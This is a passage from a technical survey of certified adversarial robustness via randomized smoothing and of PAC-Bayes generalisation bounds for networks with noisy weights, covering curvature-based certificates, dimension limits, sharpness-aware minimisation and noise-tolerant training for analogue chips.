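Let q(x) again be the smoothed probability of class A, the average of h(x + U), where h is 1 if the base classifier returns A and 0 otherwise. Although h jumps at the decision boundary, q has derivatives of every order. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, obtain them by differentiating the Gaussian density and leaving h alone. Doing this twice along a unit vector u gives

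uᵀ∇²q(x)u = E[h(x + U)(Z² − 1)]/σ², with Z = uᵀU/σ.

The factor Z² − 1 is positive when |Z| > 1 and negative when |Z| < 1. Since h lies between 0 and 1, the average is largest when h equals 1 exactly where |Z| > 1, and it then comes to 2φ(1). The opposite choice gives −2φ(1). Hence

|uᵀ∇²q(x)u| ≤ 2φ(1)/σ² ≈ 0.48/σ².

The bound depends only on the noise level, so it is the same for every base classifier. It is the best possible, because a classifier that returns A only within a distance σ of some hyperplane attains the bound at points on that hyperplane.

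These are derivatives of the smoothed function, whereas the second-order approximation uses derivatives of the unsmoothed function at a single point. For example, the step function has zero slope at s = 1, but the smoothed step has a slope of 0.11 there when σ = 0.5. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the Taylor series of q around any point converges to q everywhere.

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) bounds the curvature of the network itself. It computes bounds on the Hessian's eigenvalues from the weights and uses them to bound the distance to the decision boundary. The method needs no noise and its guarantee holds with certainty, but it requires differentiable activation functions, and the eigenvalue bounds can become very large in deep networks. For MNIST networks with two, three and four layers, it found a provably nearest boundary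 point for 44%, 23% and 20% of images.

### The worst classifier with a given gradient

Let p be the probability of class A at x, and let G be the length of ∇q(x). The curvature bound gives a simple guarantee:

q(x + δ) ≥ p − G‖δ‖ − φ(1)‖δ‖²/σ².

The probability of class A stays above ½ as long as the right-hand side exceeds ½. However, this bound is loose, because no single classifier has the greatest downward curvature all the way from x to x + δ.

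Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, find the exact worst case for given p and G. Let r = ‖δ‖/σ, and let Z now be the noise along δ in units of σ. In these units, the density ratio from Cohen's proof is exp(rZ − r²/2). The classifier that loses the most must keep the averages of h and of hZ at their measured values, and minimising under these two constraints gives h = 1 wherever

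exp(rZ − r²/2) ≤ λ₁ + λ₂Z

for some constants λ₁ and λ₂. An exponential curve is convex, so it lies below a straight line on a single interval a < Z < b. The worst classifier therefore returns A in a slab between two parallel planes. The limits a and b solve

Φ(b) − Φ(a) = p and φ(b) − φ(a) = σG,

and the probability after the change is

Φ(b − r) − Φ(a − r).

The certified radius is σ times the value of r at which this equals ½.

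At the largest gradient that p allows, a is minus infinity, so the slab becomes a half-space and the radius equals Cohen's. When the gradient is zero, the slab is centred on x. The certificate is tight because the slab is a possible base classifier with the measured p and G, and its smoothed prediction is tied at the certified distance.

Mohapatra and colleagues derived the same certificate independently. They call it first-order because it uses the first derivative, while Levine and colleagues call it second-order because it limits the curvature.

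A zero gradient gives the largest gain. The table shows the radius in that case, in multiples of σ.

| p | Probability only | Simple curvature bound | Exact certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.58 |

The gain shrinks to 11% at p = 0.99. The gradient can be zero even when the errors lie in just two regions on opposite sides of the input, each with half the total error probability. An attacker then moves towards one of them, and halving a probability that is already small changes Φ⁻¹ very little.

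The previous section's classifier on a line, which returns class 2 only near zero, is more robust than the gradient can certify. At x = 0 and σ = 1, the gradient is zero by symmetry. Using it raises the certified radius from 0.1 to 0.43, but the smoothed classifier never changes its answer. The worst-case classifier has the same value and gradient of q at x = 0, but returns class 1 in the middle and class 2 outside. The second derivative of q would distinguish the two, since it is about +0.41 for the real classifier and −0.45 for the worst case.

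### Why the gradient is expensive to measure

A larger gradient means a smaller radius, so a valid certificate needs an upper confidence bound on G. (Levine and colleagues write at one point that a lower bound is enough, but their theorem provides the upper bound.) They estimate G² from pairs of independent draws U and U′, using

σ⁴G² = E[(U·U′) h(x + U) h(x + U′)].

The product U·U′ is typically of size σ²√d. Averaging n pairs therefore leaves an error of order √(d/n) in σ²G², so the number of draws has to grow in proportion to d to keep this error constant.

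This certificate needs too many draws to be practical for an ImageNet picture. With 1.25 million draws and a failure probability of 0.0005, the error bound in Levine and colleagues' theorem is 5.4, but σ²G² cannot exceed 1/(2π), or about 0.16. They tested the certificate on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, and even then saw no significant increase in radius below 10 million draws.

Mohapatra and colleagues use the draws more efficiently by splitting them into two groups, averaging the noise times the vote within each group, and multiplying the two averages. This pairs every draw in one group with every draw in the other, so the main error falls to order √d/n and the number of draws needed grows only with √d. With the same 1.25 million draws, their error term is about 0.001.

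Levine and colleagues instead avoid the gradient. Their dipole smoothing runs the classifier on both x + U and x − U and measures two probabilities: S, that both copies receive class A, and N, that x + U does and x − U does not. Errors at two opposite points cannot both lie in the direction of a single attack, so frequent opposite errors imply a larger radius. The guarantee is

q(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(N) − r) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + S)/2) − r) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − S)/2) − r).

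For a half-space this reduces to Cohen's bound, and for N = 0 it gives the centred slab. S and N are ordinary probabilities, so the accuracy of their estimates does not depend on d. However, the same number of network runs gives half as many independent draws, and the certificate requires bounds on two quantities instead of one.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at σ = 0.25, dipole smoothing increased the radius modestly, mainly with a million network runs per image and for images whose radius was small. Where the radius was already large, the extra estimation error sometimes reduced it, typically by less than 1%. Mohapatra and colleagues' less computationally demanding gradient estimate also increased the Euclidean radius only marginally on Cohen's networks. Because the certificate is tight, no proof could guarantee a larger radius from the same two measurements.

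The gradient helps more when the attacker's change is limited in ℓ1 length, the sum of its absolute values. The attacker may then put the whole change into one coordinate. Suppose the boundary is a plane at Euclidean distance a that depends equally on all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who changes only one value must change it by a√3,072, or about 55a, to cross the plane. The class probability alone certifies an ℓ1 radius of only a, because without the gradient we can't rule out a plane perpendicular to one coordinate axis.

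Mohapatra and colleagues accordingly report significant gains for ℓ1 attacks, and for Euclidean attacks on the red channel alone. Uniform noise still gives larger ℓ1 radii but does poorly for Euclidean distance.

### Certificates for predicted numbers

A regression network predicts a number f(x), such as a person's age, so there are no class votes to count. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) smooth the network by taking the average g(x) = E[f(x + U)] and certify a radius R within which g changes by at most a chosen tolerance ε.

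Let C be the variance of f(x + U). The change in g is the average of f − g(x) times the density ratio minus 1. The density ratio has variance exp(R²/σ²) − 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change to √C √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1). This gives

R = σ√log(1 + ε²/C).

The gradient of g, with length G, improves the bound. The part of f that is linear in the noise contributes σ²G² to the variance and changes g by at most RG. Only the rest of the variance remains unexplained, and the largest possible change becomes

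RG + √(C − σ²G²) √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

For σ = 0.5, C = 1 and ε = 0.1, the variance alone certifies a radius of 0.05. If the gradient is also known to be zero, the certified radius is 0.19. The gain is much larger than for a confident classification because the unexplained part of the change grows with R² rather than R when R is small.

Zhang and Frank also add the mean and the known range of the output, which requires a numerical solution. They compare this with α-smoothing, an earlier method that measures how often the noisy output stays within an accepted range. The table gives the mean certified radius over 100 images, using the best noise level for each method.

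| Task and tolerance | α-smoothing | Mean and variance | Mean, variance and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of MNIST digits, 10° | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| Age from a photograph, 6 years | 0.817 | 1.651 | 2.152 |

On the rotation task, the gradient certificate worked best at σ = 0.75 and the other two at σ = 0.06. Among images certified at radius 0.05, the gradient certificate's average prediction error was somewhat larger, at 4.4° compared with about 3.5° for the others. The comparison with α-smoothing is also inexact, because that method's guarantee concerns the distance from the unsmoothed prediction.

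The confidence intervals for C and G are accurate only in the limit of many draws, unlike the Clopper–Pearson bound for votes. In a test with 100 rotated digits, an attack succeeded within the certified radius for two of them. Zhang and Frank attribute these two failures to sampling error, and they are within the failure rate the method allows.

### What dimension does to the radius

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194. Certified radii are much smaller, near 1, because they depend only on the component of the noise in the direction of the attack.

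Wu and colleagues (2021) proved a limit on the Euclidean radius for any noise density that is continuous and symmetric about the origin. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates it as

R < (5/√d) Ψ⁻¹(p/(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷)),

where Ψ⁻¹(p) is the radius of the ball that contains a share p of the noise. The paper concludes that the certified radius diminishes as d grows. For Gaussian noise, though, Ψ⁻¹ is itself close to σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ in any high dimension. The Euclidean radius has to shrink only if one holds the total length of the noise fixed.

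Dimension has a more direct effect on other measures of distance. The ℓp length of a change δ is (Σᵢ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and the ℓ∞ length is the largest change to any coordinate. If every value in the image changes by one step on the 0-to-255 scale, the change has an ℓ∞ length of 1/255 but a Euclidean length of 1.52, more than most of the radii certified at σ = 0.5. In d dimensions, a Euclidean radius R guarantees an ℓp radius of only R/d^(1/2 − 1/p) for p > 2, and R/√d for ℓ∞.

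More noise would help, but the amount needed is too much for images. Certifying a change of 0.01 in every value at p_A = 0.99 would require Gaussian noise with σ = 1.67, which is larger than the range of each value.

Three papers from February 2020 asked whether another noise distribution could do better:

- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume independent noise with the same distribution in every coordinate. For a broad class of such distributions and p > 2, the largest certifiable ℓp radius falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), the rate that Gaussian noise already achieves. Uniform noise in an ℓ1 ball is worse, with a radius of order 1/d.
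- Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, allow other noise but assume that the certificate uses only the probability of the correct class. They reach the same rate for p > 2 and find that Gaussian noise is optimal up to constants.
- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution but ask it to protect every base classifier. If κ is the gap in probability between the top two classes, a radius ε requires a noise variance of order at least d^(1 − 2/p) ε²(1 − κ)/κ² in 99% of the coordinates.

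These results describe growth with d only up to constant factors, so they don't give the largest radius for a particular image size. They also don't rule out better certificates, because a certificate needs to protect only the classifier in use. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that all the derivatives of a smoothed probability at one input together determine its exact safe region. Nobody can measure all of them, but partial information may be enough to improve the certificate.

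### Asking the classifier more questions

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures the probability of the correct class under two noise distributions, only one of which is used by the smoothed classifier. The certificate is computed for the worst case among all base classifiers that agree with both measurements.

Their main theorem assumes that the base classifier is correct for every noise vector shorter than some length T, where a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise is shorter than T. In high dimension T is then close to σ√d. The smoothing noise is a generalised Gaussian, with density proportional to

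‖u‖^(−2k) exp(−‖u‖²/2τ²),

where k is just below d/2 and τ is set so that the mean squared length is still σ²d. The other distribution is the same noise cut off at length T, which checks the assumption.

The generalised Gaussian helps because the length of its draws varies widely. With the value of k used on ImageNet, half the draws have squared length below 0.92σ²d. A change of length r is nearly perpendicular to most draws, so it adds about r² to their squared length. More than half the draws therefore stay within T when r is below about 0.29σ√d, so the smoothed classifier stays correct. Ordinary Gaussian noise has almost constant length, so the same argument gives a radius of only order d^(1/4).

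The theorem guarantees a certified radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. For an ImageNet image this is 7.8σ, twice the largest radius Cohen's procedure can certify with 100,000 draws. The guarantee also implies an ℓ∞ radius that does not shrink with dimension.

In practice, a finite sample cannot prove that the classifier is correct on every short noise vector, and the remaining uncertainty quickly suppresses the √d growth. Li and colleagues compared double sampling with the usual certificate at 100,000 draws in total, using generalised Gaussian noise for both. The figures are certified accuracies in per cent, for networks trained on noisy images.

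| Data and certificate | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, usual | 96.9 | 88.4 | 25.5 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, double sampling | 97.0 | 89.8 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, usual | 41.3 | 18.9 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, double sampling | 42.7 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, usual | 47.0 | 33.2 | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet, double sampling | 48.4 | 35.3 | 18.7 | 5.7 |

Double sampling improves almost every entry, by up to 8.6 percentage points. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise, with the strongest training methods and the usual certificate, does as well or slightly better. The theorem shows that the dimension barrier depends on what one measures, but the experiments have not yet produced radii that grow with √d.

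*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) uses any number of extra noise distributions to study the base classifier. The smoothed classifier keeps its original noise, so the extra measurements don't reduce its accuracy. They help most where the decision boundary bends sharply. For uniform noise in a ball and an error region shaped like a narrow cone, the probability guaranteed by the usual certificate can approach zero in high dimension even though the true probability stays near one.

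They also show that the usual certificate for uniform noise can be the best possible at an input only if the probability of the correct class falls as the ball grows. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with such noise, this probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so a better certificate exists for those images.

With enough noise distributions, the guaranteed probability can come as close as desired to the true worst case. The proof divides the input space into small cubes and measures the classifier on each. Even two cubes per coordinate would make about 10⁹²⁵ cubes for a CIFAR-10 image. Prior knowledge can sharply reduce the number of measurements needed. For example, if the decision boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at a known point, two noise distributions determine its angle. Ettedgui and colleagues did not implement a certificate for real networks. Computing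 the worst case from many measurements remains a hard optimisation problem.

### Error under noise and the nearest error

The formula for the certified radius also appears in work on the base classifier. Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, relate its error rate μ under Gaussian noise to the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. If the errors fill a half-space, that distance is exactly

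−σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.5, the nearest error is thus at a distance of 1.16, far less than the typical noise length of 194. We would therefore expect a classifier that makes occasional mistakes under noise to be vulnerable to small adversarial changes.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality supports part of this conclusion for error regions of any shape. If μ is at most ½, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For the clean image itself, the formula is only an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the shape of the error region:

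| Error region | Error rate | Estimated distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 1% | 2.33σ | 2.33σ |
| Beyond either of two parallel planes | 1% | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |
| Beyond any of 1,000 perpendicular planes | 1% | 2.33σ | 4.26σ |
| Outside a sphere, with 150,528 coordinates | 1% | 2.33σ | 390σ |
| Beyond one plane, with ten other coordinates positive | 0.0155% | 3.61σ | σ |

The estimate is too low when errors lie in many directions, because each direction adds to the error rate without bringing the nearest error closer. It is too high when errors fill only a narrow part of the space beyond the boundary, as in the last row. There, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer for changes up to 3.61σ, but the base classifier makes a mistake after a change only slightly longer than σ. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to a system that uses the base classifier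 alone.

Measuring the error rate at a second noise level can reveal some of these cases. For a half-space, the estimated distance is the same at σ and 2σ. In the last row of the table, the estimate rises from 3.61σ to 6.9σ, and with 1,000 planes the error rate at 2σ is almost 100%. Agreement between noise levels is weaker evidence than disagreement, because an error region very close to the image can be too small for any realistic number of draws to hit.

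## Generalisation bounds for networks with noisy weights

The certificates in the last two sections rely on noise in the input. PAC-Bayes bounds use noise in the weights instead, and give an upper limit on the error on unseen data. This limit depends on how well a network fits its training set after random changes to its weights. Like the certificates, the bounds use the exact average over Gaussian noise and need no second-order approximation. But they apply to networks whose weights stay random, and extending them to the original network takes a further step.

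### Noisy weights take fewer bits to state

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) starts from the principle that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the training targets. The paper describes a sender who knows the training inputs and targets and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights and then its errors, so that the receiver can reconstruct the targets.

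A weight that tolerates noise is cheap to send. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a Gaussian distribution P for the weight. Training produces another Gaussian, Q, which is centred on the trained value and as wide as the noise the weight tolerates. The message then works as follows:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value w from Q.
2. The sender transmits w in a code based on P, which takes about −log P(w) plus a constant for the precision.
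3. The sender transmits the errors that the network makes with these weights.
4. The receiver reconstructs the targets, runs the same training algorithm and so recovers Q. From Q and w, the receiver can work out the random bits from the first step.

Those random bits are worth −log Q(w) plus the same constant, and they count as a refund because the receiver has obtained them too. This "bits-back" scheme, which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to work by Wallace in 1990, has an average net cost of

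KL(Q‖P) = E[log(Q(w)/P(w))], with w drawn from Q.

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far Q is from P. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trained weight is 0.5. Sending the weight takes 9.4 bits if it tolerates noise of only 0.001, but 2.8 bits if it tolerates noise of 0.1. Noise also makes the network's errors larger, so they take more bits to send. Hinton and van Camp therefore adjust the means and noise levels during training to minimise the total number of bits.

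They reject a linear approximation for the expected squared error because it would require small noise, and their method is meant to allow large noise. For a network with one hidden layer and linear outputs, they calculate the expected error exactly from the mean and variance of each hidden unit's output.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

A short message suggests good generalisation but doesn't guarantee it. In 1999, McAllester proved a bound that gives such a guarantee and contains the same KL divergence. The prior P is now a distribution over all of a network's weights, fixed without looking at the training data. The posterior Q is another such distribution, which may depend on the data in any way and, despite its name, doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule.

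Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, let L_S be its average over n independent training examples, and let L_D be the population loss. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, every posterior Q satisfies

E_Q[L_D(w)] ≤ E_Q[L_S(w)] + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))].

The square root is the complexity term. Because the bound holds for all Q at once, one can choose Q after training.

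To prove the bound, let Δ(w) be the amount by which L_D(w) exceeds L_S(w), or zero if it doesn't. For any fixed w, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that Δ(w) is large, so the average of exp(2(n − 1)Δ(w)²) over training sets is at most n. Since P doesn't depend on the data, this is still true when we also average over w drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the average of exp(2(n − 1)Δ(w)²) over P is at most n/δ.

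To pass from P to Q, one uses the fact that for any function F of the weights,

E_Q[F] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(F)].

With F = 2(n − 1)Δ², the right-hand side is at most KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ). The square of the average Δ is no larger than the average of Δ², and rearranging gives the bound.

Now let P and Q be isotropic Gaussians with the same noise level σ, centred on w₀ and w. A draw from Q is w + U, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities there is

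(‖w + U − w₀‖² − ‖U‖²)/2σ² = (‖w − w₀‖² + 2U·(w − w₀))/2σ².

The term in U averages to zero, so

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/2σ².

For example, if the trained weights lie at distance 10 from w₀ and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000 nats. With 60,000 training examples and 95% confidence, log(n/δ) is 14 and the complexity term is 0.20. Halving σ quadruples the divergence to 20,000 nats and raises the complexity term to 0.41. This calculation does not use the number of weights, though training a larger network may move the weights further from w₀.

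For classification errors, where each loss is 0 or 1, Langford and Seeger proved a sharper version. Let a be the average training error under the noise and b the average error on unseen data. Then

a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (n − 1),

and the bound is the largest b that satisfies this. The improvement is greatest when a is small. In the example with 5,000 nats, if the noisy network makes no training errors, the bound on its error falls from 20% to 8%.

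### How much noise to use

More noise lowers the complexity term but usually raises the average training loss. To see the balance, suppose the loss without noise is zero and the second-order approximation holds with a Hessian trace of 10. The noise then adds 5σ² to the training loss. With the same distance, sample size and confidence as before, the bound is as follows:

| Noise level σ | Added training loss | Complexity term | Bound |
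|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.408 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.204 | 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.078 | 0.164 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.103 | 0.30 |

If we ignore the small logarithmic term, the best noise level is the cube root of D/(2T√n), where D is the distance and T the trace, which gives 0.127 here. A flatter loss allows more noise and so reduces the bound, which is the formal link between flatness and generalisation.

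The prior's noise level must not depend on the data, but one can still choose the best of four levels after training if one lists them in advance and allows the bound for each a failure probability of δ/4. This adds log 4, or about 1.4, to the bound's numerator, which is in the thousands.

Only this illustration uses the Hessian. The theorem itself needs just the average training loss under noise.

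### From two hidden units to millions of weights

Langford and Caruana (2002), in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, first computed such bounds for trained networks. For each weight, they searched for the noise level that lowered training accuracy by a fixed amount, such as 1%, while keeping the other weights fixed. They then rescaled all the noise levels together until adding noise to every weight at once lowered accuracy by the same amount. Their networks had two hidden units and were trained on 100 or 200 examples. The best earlier bound, for the network without noise, was above 100, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound for the noisy network was two to three orders of magnitude lower and was below 1.

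This search fails in large networks, where a single weight often has no noticeable effect on accuracy. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) therefore treated the bound itself as a loss and minimised it by gradient descent. This gave the first explicit non-vacuous bounds, meaning error bounds below 100%, for trained networks with many more weights than training examples.

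They used the 55,000 training images and 10,000 test images of MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. Their networks had one to three fully connected hidden layers of ReLUs. After ordinary training, they gave every weight its own noise level, starting with more noise for larger weights. They then adjusted the centre of the noise, all the noise levels and the width of the prior together, using a smooth logistic loss in place of the classification error. They took 200,000 steps, drawing new noise at each one.

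Centring the prior on the random initial weights gave much better bounds than centring it on zero, because training seldom reverses the arrangement of hidden units set by the initial weights. Swapping two hidden units can move the weights a long way, even though it leaves the network's function unchanged.

Finally, they drew 150,000 noisy networks to estimate the average training error, allowed for the sampling error, and computed the sharper form of the bound. Each bound holds with probability 0.965.

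| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error without noise | Training error with noise | Test error with noise | KL in nats | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
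| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | Vacuous |

The square-root form would give 24.5% instead of 16.1% for the smallest network in the table. The largest network has five times as many weights, but its bound is only 6 percentage points higher.

In the last row, which is a control, the network fitted random labels almost perfectly, so it had the capacity to memorise. But its weights tolerated little noise, and the KL divergence was nearly 40 times as large as with true labels. The bound therefore distinguishes learning from memorising without using the test set.

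The bound is a poor estimate of error, at five to six times the measured error of the noisy networks. The 10,000 test images alone give an upper limit only about half a percentage point above the measured error. The result is useful as an explanation because it shows that tolerance to noise is enough to guarantee some generalisation, though not as much as was observed.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

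The distance ‖w − w₀‖ is large because a prior centred on random weights contains no information about the task. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) train the centre of the prior on one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. The bound is still valid because the prior is independent of the examples used to compute the bound.

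Suppose we train w₀ on 30,000 of the 60,000 examples, and further training moves the weights by a distance of only 1. At σ = 0.1, the divergence falls from 5,000 nats to 50. The complexity term falls from 0.20 to about 0.03, even though the bound uses only the other 30,000 examples.

The tighter bound is less useful for explaining generalisation, however. If the weights don't move after the first stage, the divergence is zero and the bound is essentially an ordinary test on held-out data, which certifies the first-stage network but doesn't show why it generalises. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues have the practical aim of training and certifying a network without setting aside a separate test set.

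They also replaced Dziugaite and Roy's training objective, which is loose when errors are rare, with two tighter ones. Their certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were much tighter than earlier ones. But the new objectives beat the old one only on MNIST, and the old one also gave better results in their implementation than it had in earlier work, so part of the improvement came from how they trained the networks.

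### Reaching the network without noise

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of networks drawn at random from Q, but not the error of the network at the centre of the noise. In principle, that network could be wrong on every input without changing the average, because a single point has probability zero under a Gaussian.

Dziugaite and Roy found that the originally trained weights were closer to the centre, relative to the noise, than any of 10,000 noisy draws. This does not bring the trained network under the bound, because in high dimension almost all draws lie in a thin shell far from the centre, and the average error over the shell does not determine the error inside it.

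The simplest way to remove the randomness is to take a majority vote among the noisy networks. In a two-class problem, at least half the networks are wrong whenever the vote is wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice the average error. For the smallest network in the table, this guarantees only that the vote's error is at most 32.2%. Votes usually do better than the average network, but the doubled bound is too loose to prove it. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report test errors for a randomly drawn network, the network at the centre and the ensemble, but their certificates apply to the randomly drawn network.

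A margin argument can bound the error of the central network itself. Suppose that, for every input, at least half the noise draws change each class score by less than γ. Then, whenever the central network misclassifies an input, at least half the noisy networks fail to score the correct class at least 2γ above every other class. The central network's error is therefore at most twice the average rate of such failures, which PAC-Bayes can bound. The difficulty is proving that the condition holds for every possible input with a small enough γ.

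*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) also concerns non-vacuous bounds for unaltered networks. The theorem behind sharpness-aware minimisation instead assumes that noise does not lower the population loss, so that the central network does at least as well as the noisy networks do on average.

### The theorem behind sharpness-aware minimisation

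Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, centre the prior on zero and give it a different noise level from the posterior. For d weights and posterior noise σ, the best prior variance is σ² + ‖w‖²/d, and the divergence is then

½ d log(1 + ‖w‖²/(dσ²)).

This is never larger than the value for equal noise levels, ‖w‖²/2σ². With ‖w‖ = 10, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 weights, it is 3,466 nats instead of 5,000. Since the best variance depends on the trained weights, Foret and colleagues choose the nearest value from a list fixed in advance. Their bound for the noisy network is

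E[L_D(w + U)] ≤ E[L_S(w + U)] + √[(¼ d log(1 + ‖w‖²/(dσ²)) + ¼ + log(n/δ) + 2 log(6n + 3d)) / (n − 1)].

Two more steps lead to the published theorem. The first replaces the left-hand side with L_D(w), assuming that noise does not lower the population loss. They expect this assumption to hold at the end of training, but the training data cannot confirm it because it concerns the population loss. For small noise, it amounts to the Hessian of the population loss having a non-negative trace.

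Then they replace the average training loss with a maximum. If σ = ρ/(√d + √log n), the noise has length at most ρ with probability at least 1 − 1/√n, and within that distance the loss cannot exceed its greatest value. The result is

L_D(w) ≤ max L_S(w + ε) + complexity term,

where the maximum is over all ε of length at most ρ, and the complexity term grows with ‖w‖/ρ. The theorem states its assumption for noise of level ρ in each weight, but the proof applies it at the much smaller level σ.

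The algorithm is designed to reduce the maximum. At each step it computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ in that direction, and computes the gradient again at the new point. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

The theorem does not justify preferring this worst-case step to random noise. The proof starts from the average and replaces it with a larger quantity, so the bound with the average is tighter. It can be far tighter, as the earlier example with 10,000 weights showed.

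The theorem is also vacuous for networks of realistic size. Foret and colleagues note that their bound exceeds 1 when ‖w‖² is greater than ρ²(exp(4n/d) − 1). For 10 million weights, 50,000 images and their usual ρ of 0.05, this happens when ‖w‖ is greater than about 0.007.

The method lowered the test error of a wide ResNet from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, steps along the gradient gave higher test accuracy than random steps of fixed length. The advantage must therefore come from something that a bound based on average noise does not capture.

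### Training with more noise than the network will face

Analogue chips store weights as electrical conductances, and random errors in these conductances make the deployed network noisy. The PAC-Bayes bound therefore applies directly, without being converted into a bound for a noiseless network.

The usual practice is to train with the noise level expected on the device. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, argue for training with more. Suppose the population loss under noise increases with the noise level. Any upper bound at a high level is then also an upper bound at a lower one, which gives

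E[L_D(w + U_test)] ≤ E[L_S(w + U_train)] + complexity term at σ_train

for σ_train > σ_test. Using the larger noise level tightens the bound whenever it lowers the complexity term by more than it raises the training loss. In the earlier table, a network that will face noise of 0.05 has a bound of 0.42 at its own noise level, but 0.24 if one uses the bound for 0.125.

Jacobson and colleagues use the second-order approximation to prove the required increase, assuming small noise and a positive Hessian trace for the population loss. The integral formula for the perturbation gap implies more generally that the loss under noise rises if the averaged trace is positive at every noise level between σ_test and σ_train.

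They tested the idea with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, so that enlarging all the weights would not make the noise relatively smaller. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs and ten draws of the test noise. The last column shows the best result from training with more noise than in the test, with the training noise level in brackets.

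| Test noise | No training noise | Equal training noise | Larger training noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.24 | 77.64 | 77.65 (0.05) |
| 0.03 | 71.95 | 75.82 | 76.26 (0.05) |
| 0.05 | 56.21 | 70.43 | 71.04 (0.06) |
| 0.07 | 47.09 | 59.39 | 61.36 (0.08) |

Most of the benefit comes from training with any suitable noise. The extra noise adds nothing to accuracy at a test noise of 0.02 and about 2 percentage points at 0.07. At 0.07, the standard deviation of accuracy across noise draws was almost 3 points, so even the largest gain is not much greater than the sampling error. Jacobson and colleagues also kept the training epoch with the highest noisy test accuracy, which probably makes all the figures somewhat too high.

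On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the network trained with the most noise had the highest noisy training loss but the best noisy test accuracy. This is stronger evidence that the effect concerns generalisation, because the network lost less accuracy on new images.

These experiments support the recommendation more than the theorem does. Jacobson and colleagues did not compute a value for their bound, and it would be vacuous here. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so even with noise as large as a typical weight, the complexity term would be about 6. A vacuous bound can still lead to a useful training method, but minimising it is not guaranteed to lower the error.

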